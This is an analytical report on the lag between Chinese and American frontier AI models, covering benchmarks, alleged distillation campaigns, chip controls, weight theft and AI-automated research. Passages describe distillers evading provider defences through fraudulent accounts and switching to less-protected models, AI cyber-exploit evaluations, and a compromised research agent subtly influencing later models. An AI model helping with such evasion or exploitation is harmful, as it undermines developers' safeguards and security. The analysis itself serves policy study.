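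AISI ran two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. The second kind simulates an attack on a whole company network. The one AISI describes in detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not try to get the best performance out of them.

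All the closed models in these comparisons came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed some of the largest jumps in attacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon an open model will match those two. CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the American government, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

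A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Followers' models can also be much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost AISI an estimated $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

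The newest reports suggest that Chinese models are falling further behind. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by three to six months. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because their developers were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

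The nine-month figure is a projection and should carry less weight than the measurements. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its tests, which pushed Chinese models slightly further behind, so part of the difference in scores comes from the new method. Even if the projection is right, nine months is well within the range of 4 to 14 months by which Chinese models have trailed since 2023.

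### Why the estimates disagree

Outsiders usually date a model from its release, but its developer may have had it for much longer. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. DeepMind had Gopher for months before describing it publicly, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it.

If a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower finishes an equally good one in August and releases it in September, the releases are five months apart but the follower was seven months behind in finishing its model. scaling01 suspects that in July 2026 American developers were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty, and thinks their more thorough safety testing might add another month to the true lag. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, so outsiders can't work out the true lag just by adding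 the leader's delay to the published figure.

The choice of tests matters even more. By scaling01's account, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which makes it a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability. Developers can also see what the index rewards and train for it. The Epoch index instead estimates a single underlying capability, C, from whatever tests a model has taken. Each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which indicates how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. In a standard form of this kind of model, the expected score is:

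Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A good result on a hard test therefore raises the estimate of a model's capability more than a good result on an easy one.

How far behind a follower appears depends heavily on the test used, as Kimi K3 shows. It beat every other model at designing web pages and was among the best at optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. In July, scaling01 extended the trends and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the Epoch index.

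A follower's model also rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier leading model, so the estimated lag depends on how the two are matched. Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early March. The lag is 5.3 months measured from GPT-5.3-Codex and 4.4 months measured from GPT-5.4 Pro. Fitting a line through all the leading models of each country gives 6.1 months.

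The lag is also shortest on the day a follower releases a model, and it grows until the follower releases a better one. If Chinese developers had released nothing better for three months after Kimi K3, their lag would have grown from about 5 months to about 8.

The margin of error in the scores also makes the lag uncertain. scaling01's preliminary score for Kimi K3 has a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scores, American models passed the bottom of that range in December 2025 and the top in April 2026. A lag estimated at 5 months could therefore be anywhere from under 3 months to about 7, even if everyone agreed on the index and the release dates.

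A gap in points can suggest a longer wait than a gap in months. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 4 months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones in 2026, meaning that closed models had reached the same level 4 months earlier. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If open-weight models improve at that rate, they will need roughly 7 months to gain 8 points and reach the closed models' 2026 level.

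### How many developers are close to the frontier

By June 2026, at least nine developers had released a model that was less than a year behind the frontier at release. OpenAI led in scores compiled by Epoch AI, and recent models from Anthropic and Google were less than two months behind at release. Meta was about four months behind. Three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, were five to seven months behind, and DeepSeek and xAI were at least eight months behind.

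Five of the nine are American and four are Chinese, though another Epoch AI table lists London-based Google DeepMind as British. Developers in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates have also released models, but none of them is among the nine. scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so.

Nine developers are a small part of the field. Shevlane reports that the papers accepted at one large machine-learning conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations. An agreement that had to cover only developers within a year of the frontier would have a manageable number of parties, though they answer to two rival governments.

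But newcomers have joined the group. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and xAI were all founded in 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, and got within a year of the frontier in about three years or less. All three had wealthy backers, so they are evidence that a well-funded newcomer could enter, but little evidence of whether one without such backing could.

Followers have also continued to need less compute than leaders. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7 on the Epoch AI index, nearly matching the 150 that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored in August 2025. Epoch estimates that training V4-Pro took about a seventh as much compute, although it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. When Meta replicated GPT-3, it had likewise spent about a seventh as much as OpenAI on the final training run.

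Far more people can use a follower's model than could build one. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their best models. The largest need expensive hardware, but in August 2025 Epoch AI found that smaller models able to run on a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the performance of frontier models.

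## How followers catch up, and how far a leader can prevent it

Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind the frontier with a small fraction of American developers' computing power. The newsletter ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding close behind the leader, who can hold the same speed with far less effort because the leader blocks the wind. It uses the term "drafting" for everything a follower gains because somebody else went first, from reading a rival's papers to stealing its model. A leader can cut off some of these gains more easily than others.

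### Ideas and people

A follower may learn which method worked from a published paper, gossip or a researcher who has changed employers, or it may work out the method from public clues. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough prompts the others to work hard to repeat it.

Rivals can sometimes repeat an AI advance quickly. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several laboratories also followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models. Neither case shows how many months the borrowed ideas saved, because nobody knows how long the same teams would have taken without them.

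DeepSeek may even owe its choice of field to a rival. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites an anonymous source who said that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. It had also been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis. If this single account is right, OpenAI gave DeepSeek the most important idea simply by putting a product on the market.

Recruiting from American laboratories seems to have mattered less to DeepSeek. A Stanford analysis cited by TIME found that more than half of the researchers behind R1 had never left China to study or work. China also has plenty of people to hire. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees there, and a growing number stay.

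### What distillation saves

American developers now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives its model a goal, such as solving a hard mathematics problem, and lets it try approaches until one works. Most of the cost goes on attempts that fail. A follower that trains on the leader's answers gets the successful attempts without paying for the failed ones. The leader can't do the same, because there is no better model for it to learn from.

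DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a popular mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. This is good evidence that the technique works for small models, but weaker evidence that it would help a large model already close to the frontier, which has less to learn from a more powerful model.

Distillation doesn't always work. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that a teacher model's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that distillation can produce very large gains in a particular area, but that in most cases developers use a model to clean up and improve data they already have, a task many models can do.

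Developers also routinely distil models with permission. They make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers do something similar, as CNAS (2026) points out. The Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop Olmo 3, one of its open models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* therefore argues against the phrase "distillation attacks" on the grounds that it will discredit a basic research technique, though it agrees that some Chinese laboratories are abusing access to American models and that stopping them is important.

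### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI alleged

In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was using distillation to build the next version of its chatbot and was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it accused seven in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and gave figures for five of them.

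| Accused company | Period | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Announced in February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Announced in February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Announced in February | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
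| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The total grew from about 16 million exchanges in the first announcement to about 190 million in the second. Some of that growth may come from better detection.

Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training, and that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude to help develop its training environments and research model architectures. If so, it got research help from the leader's model as well as training data.

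These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic attributes the campaigns with high confidence, based on network addresses and account data, and said in February that other companies had seen some of the same actors. But it has also asked Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible. The number of exchanges shows how hard a follower tried but is weak evidence of how much it gained. In the spring, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the American companies had not yet provided evidence of how much Chinese progress relied on distillation. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. As with R1, text on the public web could explain some of this resemblance.

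The accused companies have said little about the details. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the accusation for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". He is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

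Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026), the Chinese government responded by complaining of American "hegemony", saying that American companies had copied Chinese models too, and threatening commercial retaliation.

The legal position is milder than the language suggests. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that the American companies treat this kind of distillation as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* points out that Anthropic is itself being sued by music publishers, who say it trained Claude on song lyrics without a licence. Anthropic says that was fair use. The lawsuits make its complaint about distillation look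 less principled, but they don't affect how much its rivals gained.

### Data that gets cheaper

Leading developers pay high prices for the newest datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of simulated tasks for a model to practise on. Sellers often offer them more widely a few months later, at much lower prices. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example of two identical developers, one of which waits and pays a tenth of the price. The developer that waits gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else.

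The tenth is only an illustration, and ChinaTalk doesn't estimate how many months this route saves. A leader could close the route by making its own environments or paying for exclusive rights, but it would then bear the whole cost.

### Chips at home and abroad

In a race between companies, the chips in a single project matter more than a country's total. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%.

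American export controls are one reason for the gap. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, credit the controls on chip-making equipment with a 50- to 100-fold American advantage over China in producing AI computing power. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by renting chips in other countries, and smugglers bring some American chips into China. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring embargoed Nvidia chips.

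Chinese developers are short of money too, as Chan told a House committee in April 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Most of them could not match American spending even if they could buy any chip, so export controls probably account for only part of the gap.

### Stolen weights

A thief who obtains the leader's weights can skip the training run and could also use the model to produce training data without the leader noticing. A theft could therefore immediately erase a lead, at least until the leader's next model. A shortage of chips would still limit how many copies the thief could run.

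The average number of months saved by theft would mean little, because one successful theft matters more than any number of failed attempts. ChinaTalk lists theft among the reasons why drafting may be worth more than distillation alone, but gives no figure for it. Fist and colleagues want American defence and intelligence agencies to agree on security guidelines for protecting weights and to build a prototype in a government facility. This would protect the model file but do nothing about distillation.

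### How much of the lag distillation explains

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the American think tank that published Fist and colleagues' report, has tried to put numbers on this. As ChinaTalk describes the calculation, it has three steps:

1. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
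3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. IFP based this on the limited evidence available, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1.

That leaves a lag of 6.5 months, which is close to the measured average of seven.

The simplest relation that produces the 13 months is one in which every doubling of the compute ratio adds the same amount to the lead:

Lead from compute = k × log₂(R)

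Here R is the ratio and k is the number of months per doubling. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so k is 3.25. The table shows how the lead, in months and before any distillation, changes with both numbers:

| Compute ratio | k = 2.5 | k = 3.25 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| 16 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 26.6 |

With k at 3.25, subtracting 6.5 months for distillation leaves a lag of 4.3 months at a ratio of 10 and about 15 months at a ratio of 100. At a ratio of 16, raising k from 2.5 to 4 increases the remaining lag from 3.5 months to 9.5. In the top left corner, the remaining lag would be negative, which would put the follower ahead of the model it was copying. Distillation can't do that, so the 6.5-month reduction must shrink as the follower gets closer. If distillation instead always recovers half the lead, the remaining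 lag is 5.4 months at a ratio of 10 and 10.8 months at a ratio of 100.

Fist and colleagues put the United States' advantage in compute at tenfold and its lead at about 8 months, and say that stopping distillation could add about 7 more. A 15-month lead from a tenfold advantage implies that k is about 4.5. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would give a lead of 18 months, not 13, so IFP's two sets of figures don't fit the same simple relation.

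The estimates of distillation's effect are also less independent than they look. Fist and colleagues attribute their figure of 7 months to "a US industry estimate", and the industry wants the government to act against distillation. Saif Khan, one of Fist's co-authors, is also Hindustan Times' source for saying that the gap could almost double without distillation.

The larger problem is that the calculation attributes the difference between the predicted and actual lag to distillation, on the assumption that Chinese and American developers get the same capability from the same compute. Published research, cheaper data and better methods could explain part of that difference. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole shortens the lag by more than 6.5 months, and also adds two months to the measured lag because American companies hold back finished models for longer. But nine months of lag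 plus more than 6.5 months of drafting is over 15 months, and the difference in compute is supposed to explain only 13.

I would therefore treat 6.5 months as a plausible guess that could easily be off by several months either way. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes before they commit to new restrictions on models.

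### Hiding the reasoning and finding the distillers

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new measures have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. Both companies are reporting on their own defences, though Tom's Hardware relays a report that DeepSeek is struggling with the change. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences.

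Even a 99% cut might leave a follower with a lot of training data. One per cent of the 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September figures is 1.9 million, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. The comparison is rough, since a model learns less from an exchange without the reasoning. But Anthropic's research found that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

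Programming skill is particularly hard to protect. A customer who pays for a model to write software has to see the code, and usually the steps the model takes to write it. A follower can run the code to check that it works and then train on it. According to ChinaTalk, programming is where Chinese developers have relied most on leaders' models. It may also be the most worrying skill for followers to copy, because it helps with both AI research and cyberattacks.

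Anthropic also looks for accounts that behave alike, traces them to an organisation and bans them together, and it can require suspicious users to prove their identity. When it banned a large group of accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to another group of accounts. Hindustan Times reports that these defences might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue.

A developer that protects its own model may only send distillers to a competitor. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American laboratory's best model, which it considered less well protected. This gives the leading companies a reason to work together, which they do through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*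 (2026) describes common methods of unauthorised distillation and warns that it can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures.

By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about distillation attempts, much as security companies do about hackers. They shared only a limited amount because they were unsure what competition law allowed, and Anthropic later asked Congress to make sharing easier. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai observed that detecting Chinese distillers had not been part of the Forum's publicly stated agenda, which was safety research and good practice.

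### Keeping the model back

A follower can't distil a model it can't use. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the general public. Limited release therefore looks like the most reliable defence against distillation, but the leader gives up most of its potential customers. The defence also works only while no other developer sells an equally good model.

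Followers can still make progress by other routes. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview, but Fist and colleagues estimated in August that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model with its capabilities by the end of 2026.

### Chip controls and rented compute

Chip controls slow a follower whichever route it takes. Anthropic argues that even large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. But controls also make copying more attractive. *The Imitation Trap* cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that shortages of chips and good data had led some Chinese laboratories to distil from Claude.

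RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says export controls have substantially slowed China, but affect the whole industry more than any single training run. A company can gather enough chips to train one good model and still have too few for experiments and serving customers. So one good Chinese model is only weak evidence that the controls have failed.

The simple relation above gives a rough estimate of how much tighter controls could add to the lag. If rented chips made up half of a Chinese developer's compute (an invented figure), losing all of them would double the ratio. With k at 3.25, the lag would eventually grow by about three months. Tom's Hardware projected a nine-month lag, which would be an increase of roughly that size, but its projection also includes the effect of better defences against distillation.

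Fist and colleagues want tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which they think could raise the American advantage from tenfold to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. If distillation were also stopped, they think the lead might exceed two years in the best case. Every tenfold increase in the advantage adds the same number of months, so each extra month requires a larger absolute increase than the last.

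Controls also encourage China to replace American chips. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips and is rewriting its software to run on them. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on a range of measures but still faced major bottlenecks. If China overcomes these bottlenecks, the controls will lose much of their effect.

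### What followers invent themselves

Followers also make their own discoveries. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, a technique that makes models more efficient, and *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in this kind of research. Suppose better methods let a Chinese developer get twice as much from each chip as an American one. The effective ratio would fall from 16 to 8, and the lead from compute from 13 months to just under 10. Distillation would then need to account for only about 3 months of catching up, about half of IFP's estimate.

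ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers have an advantage in methods. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so they should usually find better methods sooner, and they can also adopt DeepSeek's published improvements. This is a good reason to doubt that such an advantage would last, though a shortage of chips does give a developer more reason to look for ways to use less compute.

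Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One report said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it difficult to pull ahead. If American companies manage to stop distillation, other Chinese laboratories will have to work without it too. They would probably fall further behind at first, but those that survived would have had to learn to improve their models without copying a leader's.

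## Whether AI that does AI research lengthens a lead

Most of the lags measured so far come from years when people did nearly all the research. Developers now hand more of it to their own models, which write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas. AISI's *Technical primer* (November 2026) explains that this could create a loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces still more capable AI. The developer with the best model might then pull away from rivals that used to keep up.

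### Why the same lag can matter more

Suppose two developers follow exactly the same path, six months apart. Whatever level the leader reaches, the follower reaches it six months later.

If growth is exponential, capability doubles in a fixed time. With a doubling time of six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. But if AI speeds up its own development, growth could accelerate. A simple curve of this kind is:

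Capability = 1 / (T − t)

Here t is today's date and T is the date at which the curve would reach infinity, both in months. The follower is where the leader was six months ago, so its capability is 1 / (T − t + 6). Dividing one by the other gives:

Leader's capability / follower's capability = (T − t + 6) / (T − t)

| Months left before T | Ratio, exponential growth | Ratio, accelerating growth |
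|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 13 |

The lag is six months in every row. Two years before T the leader is 25% more capable than the follower, and two weeks before T it is 13 times more capable. No real system reaches infinite capability, so the curve has to flatten at some point. The follower goes through the same rise six months later, but by then the leader may already have used its advantage.

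Growth can also slow in percentage terms. If each developer's capability rose with the square of the time since it started, a leader with a six-month head start would be four times as capable as the follower 12 months after the leader started, but only about 1.2 times as capable after 60 months.

### When the loop sustains itself

Which curve applies depends on whether AI's help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this using algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less training compute to reach a given level of performance. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

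They describe each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. In simplified notation, the strength of the whole loop is:

Total = a + b × c

- **a** is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of further improvement. It is below 1 if ideas get harder to find quickly enough.
- **b** is the effect of AI capability on the rate of improvement.
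- **c** is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

If the total is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising even without more people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, the growth rate falls unless developers keep adding people or chips. The curve 1 / (T − t) corresponds to a total of 2.

With made-up values of 0.4 for a, 0.8 for b and 0.5 for c, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so progress slows. If models became twice as useful to researchers, b would be 1.6 and the total would be 1.2, so progress would accelerate. The elasticities can change later, so an acceleration could start and then run into a shortage of chips or data.

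In a rough calculation with real data, Cunningham and colleagues also found that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimated that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, but is rising. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, an increase of 9% per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, compared with about 7 times at 15%.

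The 9% depends partly on how much engineers think AI helps them, so it is weak evidence that the threshold is still far away. The speed of progress doesn't settle how far away it is either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that a loop can start amplifying itself before anyone sees progress accelerate.

Even a self-sustaining loop would not necessarily lengthen the lag. In the example above, both developers have the same loop and stay six months apart.

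### What would change the lag itself

The lag changes when one developer's research speeds up earlier, or by more, than the other's. Suppose the leader and the follower have both been gaining 14 points a year on Epoch's index, with the follower 7 points, or six months, behind. The leader's AI then doubles its pace to 28 points a year. A year later, their positions depend on when the follower's pace doubles too:

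| Follower doubles its pace | Leader's advantage after a year | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| On the same day as the leader | 7 points | 3 months |
| Six months after the leader | 14 points | 6 months |
| Not within the year | 21 points | 9 months |

The first row shows the effect Kokotajlo had overlooked, which is that a fixed advantage amounts to less time when everyone moves faster. In the last row, the follower would need another 18 months at its old pace to reach the leader's current level.

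A leader can delay the follower's speed-up by keeping its best models and methods private, so that others can't distil the models or use them for research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automation of research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Anthropic, for example, removed much of the detail from an outside report on its research. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the speed-up might give others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right about the roadmap, rivals could copy at least some of what Anthropic has learned once it gets out.

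A leader with more compute can also run more automated researchers and more of the experiments they propose. Revenue can add to this advantage, because better models earn money that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended version of their model, and Sytsma includes a similar one in his model for RAND.

Automation may also change who can enter the field. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has imagined companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A newcomer that could rent AI systems that do good research would need fewer human researchers but more chips.

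Several things could shorten the lag. The simplest is that leaders sell their models. If a follower can rent the leader's best model on the day the leader's own researchers get it, both may speed up at once, as in the first row of the table. Anthropic claims, for example, that Alibaba used Claude to help research model architectures. On 17 November OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, its first externally released model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. In one test, Astra cut the training time of a small language model by an average of 43%, compared with 15% for a sister model, according to *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist. That was a short experiment on a small model, so it doesn't show that a customer could speed up frontier research by as much.

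Theft would have a larger effect if leads compounded, because the thief would get the tool producing the lead. AI systems that do research also give attackers another way into a laboratory, since they have insider access to its code, data and models. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that an attacker who compromised such a system could subtly influence later models.

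The leader may also hit a limit first. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's time to review code had become the constraint at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI did 55% of the work in a project 12 times faster, the project would take about half as long. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 45% of the original time.

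Followers can catch up while the leader waits for human reviewers. But if the limit is chips for experiments, the developer with the most chips can make the most progress before reaching it. A bottleneck therefore helps followers only if the leader can't pay to relieve it more easily than they can.

### How much of the research AI already does

Most public figures on how much AI contributes to AI research come from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic says that Claude now leads 26% of its model research and development, up from below 1% in February. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic defines "leads" as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. therandomarchivist reports OpenAI as saying that by August its agents were working 3.1 days for each day its human researchers worked.

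These figures measure how much work AI does, which can rise quickly without speeding up progress much. For example, an agent may spend three days on a task a person would have skipped. Sarma and colleagues found that laboratories don't systematically report how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas, or how much compute they give to AI-directed experiments.

In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

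### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside, from mid-August to late October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and internal estimates of AI's contribution.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic had recently estimated somewhat smaller speed-ups, of at least 1.5 times in September and 1.7 times in the safety report for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the Haiku report's because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

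| Estimate | Value | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research and development that Claude leads | 26% | Anthropic |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |
| Speed-up in benchmark progress | 1.7 times | Anthropic |
| Speed-up in benchmark progress, with newer internal models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, using Anthropic's index and data |
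| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | About 80% | METR, as a rough judgement |

METR considered the twelvefold figure very weak evidence, because staff gave quick answers and a gain in individual productivity is not the same as a gain for the whole company. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but much less sure of the 80% figure. Staff said that AI mostly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions.

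The doubling is better evidence than a staff survey, but it is still uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and thought progress might have been unusually slow in the period it used for comparison. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement at other work. Similarly, in Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI could become much better at AI research without improving as much at economically valuable work in general.

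METR is independent of Anthropic and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it free use of their models. But METR's data was not independent of Anthropic, which could remove non-public information from the report and took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should need to.

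METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. The AI Futures Project names METR's report as the biggest single influence on its new forecast, which therefore adds little independent support to METR's findings. In that forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast gave that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, there will be an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff. Mowshowitz, who relied less on METR's report, puts the chance of this at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's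 No Time*. He argues that forecasters should have made many of these changes months earlier, because of what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace.

METR's finding is also about one company's speed, not its lead. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and that this was beginning to happen across the industry. If OpenAI and Google sped up when Anthropic did, the lags between them could have stayed the same or shrunk.

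Public rankings from March show little sign of a lengthening lead. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports ratings from a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers (Stanford HAI, 2026). Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, OpenAI's 1,481 and DeepSeek's 1,424. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61%. But these voters may not notice which model is better at research.

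### How to tell a compounding lead from a constant one

The most direct test is to measure how long after the leader a follower reaches each new level of capability. If the delay is 6 months at three successive levels, the lead is constant, even if the gap in their scores widens. Delays of 6, 8 and then 11 months would suggest that the lead is compounding. The test has to use the dates when the developers finished their models, because a leader that waits longer before each release can make a growing lead look constant.

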